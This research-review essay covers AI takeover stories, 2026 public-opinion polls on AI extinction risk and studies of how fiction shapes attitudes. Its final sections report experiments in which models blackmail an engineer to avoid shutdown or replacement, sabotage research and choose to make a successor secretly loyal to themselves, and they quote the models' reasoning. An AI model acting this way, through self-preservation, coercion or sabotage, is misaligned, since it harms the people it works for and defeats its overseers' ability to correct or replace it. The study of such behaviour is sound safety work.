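### What the takeover may crowd out

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars online, from fields including computing, literature and education, and asked which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They described the dominant stories as extreme, with AI either solving every problem or destroying everybody, and blamed science fiction, the media and large technology companies.

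The missing stories were more modest, about cooking, gardening, caring for old people or tracking bird migration. One participant with very poor eyesight was looking forward to self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. A disagreement like this is hard to fit into a plot about humans fighting machines.

The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence is, but they agreed that talk of it distracts people from what AI could do for them and leaves less room for critics and a wider range of voices. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British charity concerned with poverty, has published similar complaints. JRF's *AI and the power of narratives* contrasts speculative worries about existential risk with the biased and incomplete data behind many current systems, and Stanley, in *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, wants more discussion of who owns and extracts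 the data. The Royal Society also says officials may spend time regulating something that needs no regulation.

This is plausible, but Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. They also asked participants to name the dominant stories, which assumes that some stories are dominant.

Whether one subject crowds out another depends on whether we count its share of coverage or its number of articles. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in a year, 20 of them on biased systems. After a scare about rogue AI, it prints 300, 40 of them on biased systems. The share has fallen from 20 to 13 per cent, but the number of articles about bias has doubled. Takeover stories would do the harm that critics describe only if total attention stayed roughly fixed, as a parliamentary committee's time might.

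The charge of distraction also assumes that takeover is far off. One scientist told Chubb and colleagues in 2020 that it was "absolute nonsense" to see AI systems as substitutes for humans, because they were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. That view was common before ChatGPT, but it now looks mistaken. People can still think that biased systems deserve more attention than extinction, but they need a better reason than AI's limited abilities.

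Frightening stories may even be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops said that such stories about nuclear power had helped the industry's engineers build safety into their working culture.

### Japan and China

Western takeover stories can't have the same effect everywhere if people in other countries grew up with different robots. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) points out that the image that stands for AI in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat. Japanese robots are more often friends or tools than slaves, and a robot with no master has no reason to revolt. Astro Boy (also called Mighty Atom) was a friendly hero in comics from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic, has no will of its own and obeys whoever has the remote control, so the danger comes from that person.

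Japanese people may share the fear even though their stories differ, since Japanese cinemas also show American films such as *The Terminator*. One of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees said that Japanese people don't share it, but Barthelmess and Furbach cite a comparison of Japanese and American university staff that found no difference between the two groups.

There is less evidence from China. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022), a thesis on how Chinese writers imagine AI, examines two stories, Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" and Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy". In Xia's story, scenes of a lonely woman living with robots that help her to cope alternate with imagined conversations between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and a machine he calls Christopher. In both strands, machines keep people in distress company. Two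 stories can't represent a national tradition, and Chinese readers also know plots in which AI is a threat, since Huanqiu has described the "AI 2027" scenario to them in detail.

### The stories in the 2026 debate

In the 2026 arguments, people mostly used the films to make a point about their opponents. Bode's complaint about a *Terminator* future is an example, since dismissing a warning as science fiction suggests that the person who gave it can't tell films from reality.

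Other writers used the age of the stories as an argument. In May 2026, a columnist wrote in Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* that AI had become more advanced but wasn't "conceptually novel", and that writers had long ago covered today's debates about consciousness and fears of machines that run amok or take people's jobs. One reader may conclude from this that the writers saw the danger coming, and another that people have been predicting disaster for a century without getting one. The age of the fear doesn't show which reader is right, because the machines that people feared did not exist for most of that century.

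Some of the people who warn about AI have also written stories. Yudkowsky and Soares put one in the middle of their book, and "AI 2027" is entirely a story, with developers, a deceptive system and a bad outcome. This makes both easy to mock. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends the method. It concedes that apocalyptic fiction may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction also lets the public examine whether such a future is plausible, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and take seriously ones that had sounded far-fetched. This works only if the writer shows the steps that lead to the outcome. A reader who doubts "AI 2027" can say at which point the system would have behaved differently, but this is hard with Skynet because the 1984 film hardly explains why it attacked.

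## What surveys and experiments have found

Most Americans now say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, though more fear people misusing AI than machines acting on their own. It is much harder to establish whether films contribute to these worries, and the few studies on this question suggest only a small effect.

### What Americans fear in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

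People can easily be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and questions that ask for a firmer judgement get lower figures. The research firm Public First asked American adults, on behalf of Politico, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The total, 63 per cent, fits the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but the largest group in that majority chose "moderate". When the magazine The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27 per cent said it was, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

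| Pollster | Who answered | When in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | US adults | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, for Politico | 2,064 US adults, online | 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 63% at least a moderate risk |
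| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |

The dates matter because Public First began polling shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. The Argument ran its poll before the July attack on Hugging Face, this year's best-known AI incident, so many voters already thought extinction likely by then.

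They didn't treat it as urgent, though. Only 6 per cent of The Argument's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about two in every 27 who expected extinction did. Some may have answered without much conviction. Others may believe extinction is likely but see nothing they could do, which would fit an older British survey in which 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

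A question about human survival also doesn't specify how AI would threaten it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Harm by autonomous agents is a broader category than a takeover, because it includes agents that break into a company to find out how their test is marked. Misuse is broader still, and people who chose it could have been thinking of fraud, false news, surveillance or weapons.

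Fear for jobs is about as common as fear for survival. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. The pollsters telephoned 1,397 adults, according to *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust*, and the margin of error was 3.3 points. But TechSpot reports that only 30 per cent of people with jobs worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. People seem more willing to believe that AI will make other people's jobs obsolete than their own.

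Two of the March questions come closer to the robots' argument that they are superior. One asked who should read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Most people (81 per cent) wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only the human and 3 per cent only the AI, so hardly anyone thought greater skill was a reason to leave the decision entirely to a machine. The other asked about taking a job with an AI program as direct supervisor, and 80 per cent were unwilling and 15 per cent were willing.

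Party politics matters for some of these fears but not for others. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet Public First found that 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap in the YouGov poll may owe more to politicians' statements about regulation than to films or television, since Donald Trump supports fast development and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wants federal action.

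Surveys also find pessimism about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. Elon University's *Poll* found that American adults expect AI to do more harm than good to each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. This fear of what people will lose by relying on machines that work as intended is closer to the fear in "With Folded Hands" than to the one in *The Terminator*.

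### How many people know the story

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey based on Cave and Dihal's scheme of four hopes and four fears, with one statement for each. The 1,078 respondents came from an online panel, weighted to match the British population. Those who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure whether they had, skipped the rest of the questions. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 for how probable the statement seemed.

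| Statement about what AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance: strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
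| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: cater to us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality: revolutionise medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The statement for "uprising" doesn't mention an uprising. A computer could become more powerful than people and still do as they ask, so the 30 per cent who thought the statement likely weren't necessarily expecting a revolt. The statement for "obsolescence" is the closest to the argument from superfluity, and it was the best known of the eight and tied for the most worrying. But it mixes work with friendship, and Cave and colleagues admit that they mistakenly blurred it with "alienation". "Inhumanity" resembles Krail's offer to turn people into Cybermen. Although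 Cybermen had been in fiction for fifty years, it was the least familiar statement and the fewest people thought it likely.

The survey asked whether people had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, but not whether they had seen it in a film or what they watched. Some results fit the theory that fiction spreads the uprising story. Men were more likely than women to know it (48 per cent against 39), and Cave and colleagues point out that publishers and film-makers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. Another result fits badly with the theory that newspapers spread the story. Tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator, so the researchers expected poorer and less educated people to know the story well, but 39 per cent of them had heard of it, compared with 47 per cent of the better-off group.

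When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 156 of the 622 who answered mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Some people who mentioned robots may have got the idea from films without saying so, but they could also have got it from real robots, such as those in car factories.

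Films feature more prominently in surveys that ask people where they learn about AI. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI in the past year, 45 per cent of those who had heard of it chose social media, 42 per cent television reports, and 40 per cent films or television shows. Only 13 per cent chose using products that contain AI. People could choose more than one source, so the figures don't show which mattered most, and the researchers did not check whether people who chose films were more afraid of AI.

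Kelley and colleagues cite two older polls. In a 2019 poll by the investment firm Blumberg Capital, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but the figure is almost useless as evidence about films because it combines all three. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19 per cent of Americans said they had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Most adults had therefore seen at least one, which is good evidence that the films reach people. It also makes the films' effect on opinion harder to measure, because few people have seen none of them and could serve as a comparison.

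Kelley and colleagues also asked an open question about the feelings AI brought to mind, and sorted the answers by category. In the United States, 30 per cent of answers expressed worry, against 14 per cent in South Korea and 9 per cent in India. These differences could come from different films, but also from jobs, incomes or experience with technology, and Indian members of survey panels are known for giving answers they think will please. The sorting also makes the results less useful for studying fiction, because the researchers put the names of films and characters, including Skynet and the Terminator, under "futuristic", so an answer of just "Terminator" did not count as worry.

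Most people in that survey had practical worries. Asked about the next ten years, 53 per cent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created and 22 per cent expected the reverse, while 52 per cent expected less privacy and 23 per cent expected more. The survey was from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and most of its authors worked at Google, which has an interest in how the public sees AI. That may have influenced their questions, although they published them.

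### How viewers can be more fearful although the film changed nobody

Several studies have found that people who watch more science fiction differ from others in their attitudes to AI, robots and gene editing. The viewing may not have produced these attitudes, because people choose what to watch, and their existing attitudes may affect that choice.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people have the chance to see a film about a robot uprising, and 400 of them distrust machines in general. The distrustful people enjoy seeing machines lose, so 60 per cent of them watch the film, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Whether or not they watch it, 70 per cent of the distrustful people and 20 per cent of the others fear AI.

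| | Saw the film | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| People who distrust machines | 240, of whom 168 fear AI | 160, of whom 112 fear AI |
| Everyone else | 180, of whom 36 fear AI | 420, of whom 84 fear AI |
| Total | 420, of whom 204 fear AI (49%) | 580, of whom 196 fear AI (34%) |

Viewers are 15 points more fearful than non-viewers, even though the film has not frightened anybody. A researcher who had measured distrust of machines could compare viewers with non-viewers within each row and find no difference. Surveys usually record age, sex and education but rarely ask about general distrust of machines, so a researcher using them would probably see only the bottom row.

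Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that people who like technology are more likely to watch robot films, so that 60 per cent of the 600 see one, but only 30 per cent of the distrustful 400 do. Suppose also that seeing the film raises the share who fear AI by ten points in both groups. Then 204 of the 480 viewers fear AI, or 42.5 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of non-viewers. The viewers are less fearful as a group even though the film made some of them afraid. A survey that found no difference between viewers and others would therefore not show that the films have no effect.

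Films also follow the news. AI was already a familiar subject when writers put an AI in charge of the 2020 *Brave New World*. If a breakthrough in AI increases both fear of AI and the number of films about it, the two will rise together even if neither affects the other.

Repeating a poll question over time doesn't isolate a film's influence. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, which has an AI villain, opened between the two polls, in May 2025. But in the same period companies put AI into more products, and the share of workers who feared for their own jobs rose by nine points, so the polls can't separate any effect of the film from the effects of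 other events that year.

The effect of real incidents on public opinion is hard to trace too. Between March and September 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and several researchers warned publicly about extinction, yet the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed, going from 55 to 53 per cent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the August sample was about the same size, that rise could be chance. In the same poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People may have changed their minds about extinction but not about AI's effect on their daily lives.

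Older polls show that people feared AI before the latest models appeared. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (March 2016) reported that 36 per cent of the British public believed the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, in a survey for the British Science Association. Three decades of *Terminator* films might explain that, but so might the warnings that well-known scientists were giving at the time. The figure can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because Quinnipiac polled people in another country and asked about concern.

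### Experiments with robots and science fiction

An experiment can avoid the problem of selection by randomly assigning what people see. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used this method to study a policy question that resembles the films, whether to ban autonomous weapons. They published the results in 2018 and describe them in Good Authority.

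Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series people had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when giving their opinion of the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. The experiment also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

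The name made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Only the most devoted viewers were more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Researchers randomly assigned who got the film questions first, so selection can't explain the lack of an overall effect. Heavy viewers' greater opposition could come from whatever led them to watch so much science fiction, since their viewing wasn't randomly assigned. Their stronger reaction to getting the film questions first is more interesting because the order was still random within that group, but results from a small part of a sample can arise by chance.

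The lack of an effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers comparing the share of opponents in two groups of 500 can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points, but could easily miss one of three or four. A list of film titles adds very little exposure to science fiction, and people who have known *The Terminator* for twenty years may not need a list to remember it.

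Still, two surveys suggest that the name made no difference to public support. In the earlier one, Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it in neutral words. She concludes that the weapons themselves frighten people and that campaigners use this fear but don't create it. She does think the name affected media coverage of the campaign, so it may have influenced editors more than the public. Few people in Young and Carpenter's sample mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

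*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, 2024) reports a survey of attitudes to AI weapons in France, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents were uncertain and knew little about these weapons, but tended to dislike them and mostly wanted them regulated. These findings from four countries make it a little less likely that Hollywood's robots are the main reason for the opposition, although American films reach all four.

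In a laboratory study, the psychologist Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film, and measured their responses at two points. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. Participants with a clearer understanding connected such robots more strongly with themselves, and those who made that connection were more open to the robots.

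If the film made people warmer towards robots, its effect was the opposite of what critics of science fiction fear. But only the first step, from the film to the clearer understanding, was tested by randomly assigning what people watched. The later steps are correlations between the participants' own answers, and someone who already liked robots could easily score high on all of them. One film also can't represent the rest, and a film that presents a robot as an individual with its own story is quite different from one in which machines hunt people. Finding out whether *The Terminator* frightens people about AI would require an experiment with that film.

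Even a laboratory study would not settle whether decades of takeover films have had an effect. In Gerbner's theory, cultivation takes years, so finding no effect in the laboratory would not count against it. A large effect measured straight after the film might also mislead, since such effects can fade, as most of the AI persuaders' effect did.

### People who know that it is only a film

Experiments usually test only whether a film frightens people, but interviews show that people can use a story without believing it. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. None were taking science or technology degrees, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and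 asked separately what they expected to happen.

Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight denied that it had influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." In the British survey, only 14 of 622 people mentioned fiction, and the difference probably comes from the question. Someone who has to define AI for a friend will think of computers or robots, but someone who has to imagine a disaster can answer quickly by naming a film, as one student did by describing the bad future as "Like the Matrix!"

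The students had more trouble imagining positive futures. They named few hopeful films and mostly described smart homes and robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it matters because people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to ask for one.

Six of the students said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic, two found it highly realistic, and most of the rest thought it exaggerated something true. The students tended to put the worst outcomes a hundred or two hundred years away. A few found the films too gloomy and became more optimistic about AI in response. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real warning because it resembles a film plot, so a takeover story could make its audience less worried.

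In the second round, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar tools, and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. Some thought the tools showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought they made the films more believable. This suggests that films influence people's views of AI most when they have no other source of information about it.

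Sixty students in one city can't represent the public. The two groups were made up of different people, and much besides ChatGPT had changed by the time of the second. A student who mentions *The Terminator* may be using the film as a convenient name for a fear she would have had without it. But the interviews explain how nearly everyone can know the story while surveys and experiments find so little effect on opinion.

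### Nobody in these studies hears the robots' offer

None of these studies isolates the invitation, or the speech in which a machine tells humans that they are weak or unnecessary. Young and Carpenter counted films about killer robots together, whether or not a robot in them invited humans to join it. The British statement about obsolescence says that machines replace the need for humans, but it is not spoken by a machine and includes no invitation. One of the Budapest students expressed a similar idea when she imagined robots and AI doing everything until "we won't be useful anymore". She was thinking of *WALL-E*, in which people sit around while machines look after them.

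A direct test would need four versions of the same story, with and without the speech and with and without the offer. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one version, then ask about fear of AI, sympathy for the machines and trust in other people. Trust matters because an offer, unlike a plain attack, gives the characters a reason to suspect one another. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, researchers would need about 1,600 people who saw the speech and 1,600 who did not. They could use the same people to test the effect of the offer. Testing whether the speech works differently when an offer follows it would take several times as many people.

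Experiments on other kinds of dystopia offer a model for studying these stories. In one series, some people saw extracts from *The Hunger Games*, some saw nothing, and others saw *Fast & Furious*, which helps to separate the effect of a dystopia from that of an exciting film. The researchers also asked a group of viewers what they thought the themes were. That check would be essential for robot stories, because viewers of *The Matrix* may remember Cypher's steak and forget Smith's case against humanity. Researchers would do better to write a new story, since so many people already know the famous films.

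## AI models that learned from stories about rebellious AI

Takeover stories may influence AI models as well as people. Developers train the models on text from the internet, which includes many of these stories, along with plot summaries and arguments about them. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave.

### How a model could learn the plot

In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous amount of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next word a little more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, and how different kinds of characters act, since a pirate and a judge would finish the same sentence differently.

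After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's answers. This post-training can't cover every situation, and in those it doesn't cover, the model may fall back on patterns from pretraining.

A model trained on stories about rebellious AI could act like the AI characters in them without wanting to survive. Suppose its instructions say that it is an AI and that an engineer is about to switch it off. If the AI fought back in 70 of every 100 such scenes in its training text (an invented figure), a model that simply continued the text would usually describe an AI fighting back. If it also controlled an email account, it might send emails to resist the shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term taken from an essay by Alex Turner.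 The idea covers any text about badly behaved AI, including news reports and safety research, and text about well-behaved AI should have the opposite effect.

### The same model with different training text

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining small models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. They made four main versions:

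- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model learned from the same text without documents that a list of terms had flagged, either because they discussed AI or because they spoke badly of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text.
- The third model learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents in which an AI does the wrong thing.
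- The fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents in which an AI does the right thing.

Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million extra documents in the form of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plots.

Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, based on the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The first set of dilemmas came from articles and podcasts, and the extra documents described similar situations. The second set came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for it so that they could see whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The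 last column gives the result after post-training, when the instructions also called the model helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | First question set | Second question set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end of pretraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
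| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI affects how a model behaves, since it chose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. But the filter removed encyclopedia articles, news and safety research along with the stories, so the result doesn't show that fiction was responsible. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to remove only the stories.

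Adding misaligned examples throughout training raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent on the first set of questions but did not change it on the second. After post-training, this model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may learn more easily what to avoid, but they say they can't fully explain the result. The timing of the examples made a large difference. When they were added only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the rate jumped to 74 per cent and stayed above the unfiltered model's after post-training.

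A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. Rates of 45 and 51 per cent are close to that, so they may come from a model that hardly understood the question. The rates of 74 and 9 per cent are much harder to explain by guessing.

The fall to 9 per cent is the largest effect of adding examples throughout training, and it carried over to the second question set. But the extra documents covered similar subjects to the questions, which probably helped. Tice and colleagues also tried training models on fiction about good AI, including public-domain novels rewritten to include one, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because stories are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a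 story about a river journey to a decision about its own shutdown.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions about which action the model would take, because a model this small can't carry out a plan. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the rates would vary by chance if they repeated the training.

### The blackmail test

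Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested larger models that could take actions. Fortune (2025) describes an early version of the test, in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and had access to its email. The model learned from the emails that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long term. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement.

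Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in a similar story, in which an executive is about to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

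Models from competing companies behaved alike, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be stories about rebellious AI, since all the models had learned from much the same internet. It could also be their similar post-training, or the tests themselves, in which the testers gave every model a goal, a threat to that goal and one obvious way to remove the threat.

Anthropic published its own explanation in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation, and concludes that a gap in the training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted by itself and used tools. The researchers think that, without relevant training, the model treated its instructions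 as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

They support this with a test in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. This is what one would expect if post-training taught the model how Claude behaves but did less to change its idea of how AIs in general behave.

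Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science-fiction stories. They had a model write new stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories were about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI stays calm or sets a boundary. They didn't test the effect of science fiction by removing it from the training text, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI in general.

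When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on these stories and a large set of documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories reduced blackmail and other bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories mattered, and say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

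Stories seem to have helped in Anthropic's work, though Tice and colleagues found them fairly ineffective. The results are compatible because Anthropic used larger models and combined the stories with documents that stated its principles directly.

The improvement doesn't prove that fiction caused the problem, since stories could teach a model good behaviour even if its bad behaviour came from elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues got a larger improvement with a method that had little to do with fiction. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the average rate of bad behaviour on three tests fell from 22 to about 1 per cent. Training on about ten times as much text, in which an AI only refused temptations like those in the tests, reduced the rate to just 15 per cent.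 The training text apparently needed to include reasons, which stories can supply through a character's thoughts and plain advice can supply too.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter article for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a footnote makes an exception for Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was below 1 per cent, and notes that later models may have seen descriptions of the test in their training text. A model that recognises the test might pass it without being any safer.

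### What fictional machines decide

If stories teach models how an AI behaves, it matters what the machines in them do. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) collected critical decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels, along with 95 scientific books. They used a language model to recall each scene, describe the dilemma and invent other things the machine could have done. This produced 9,056 questions. People judged the answers to 51 of them, which came from six works including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*.

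The fictional machines' decisions matched people's judgement in only 21.2 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's judgement about which actions were acceptable 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when it also had a list of rules to follow. Those rules were Asimov's Three Laws, which a model had amended once. With Asimov's original wording, the figure was 91 per cent.

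The low score for fictional machines comes from at most 51 decisions in six works, several of them famous for their disasters, so it can't represent all 824 works. Only three people judged the answers, and these figures exclude every answer they disagreed on. The model's recall of the stories was also unreliable. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches its missiles to protect life on the planet, but in the film it does so because it considers humans a threat to itself.

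Sermanet and colleagues also used a model to label the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common label, at 14.8 per cent, was that the machine misinterpreted its instructions. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1 per cent. If Claude learned self-preservation from science fiction, it learned it from a minority of stories, though these include the stories of HAL and Skynet, which people write about far more than most other fictional machines.

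The model drew this rule from *R.U.R.*: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Čapek's robots could easily have used the exception, because they claimed that humans oppressed them. In a later round of amendments, the model identified this loophole and forbade self-defence that might harm a human.

Gemini must have learned these plots, since it wrote the questions from memory, yet its answers still rejected most of what the machines did. When Sermanet and colleagues instructed it to swap good and bad, its agreement with people fell from 79.4 to 23.3 per cent, close to the fictional machines' score. A long list of detailed rules prevented most of the fall. So a model can learn both the machine's choice and the decent one, and a few words in its instructions may determine which it favours.

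Sermanet and colleagues go too far in concluding that capable models will have common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. They asked a model to judge written answers, some about a thought experiment as famous as the paperclip maker, but a model that judges an action to be wrong may still take it. In Anthropic's test, one model wrote in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", and then went on to blackmail Kyle.

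### Do models make the robots' speech?

Kutasov and colleagues quote some of the reasoning behind the blackmail. The model writes that its main goal, which came from its instructions, is to serve American interests, and that it can't do so once it is switched off. It calls the affair useful leverage and its decision an "ethical gray area". It doesn't call humans weak or superfluous or claim that machines should rule. This is closer to HAL, who kills to complete a mission humans gave him, than to Radius.

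The model offers to keep Kyle's secret in exchange for its survival, but it does not invite him to join its side. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same position reasoned that people should switch off an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid being switched off, an argument unlike any made by the machines in the stories above.

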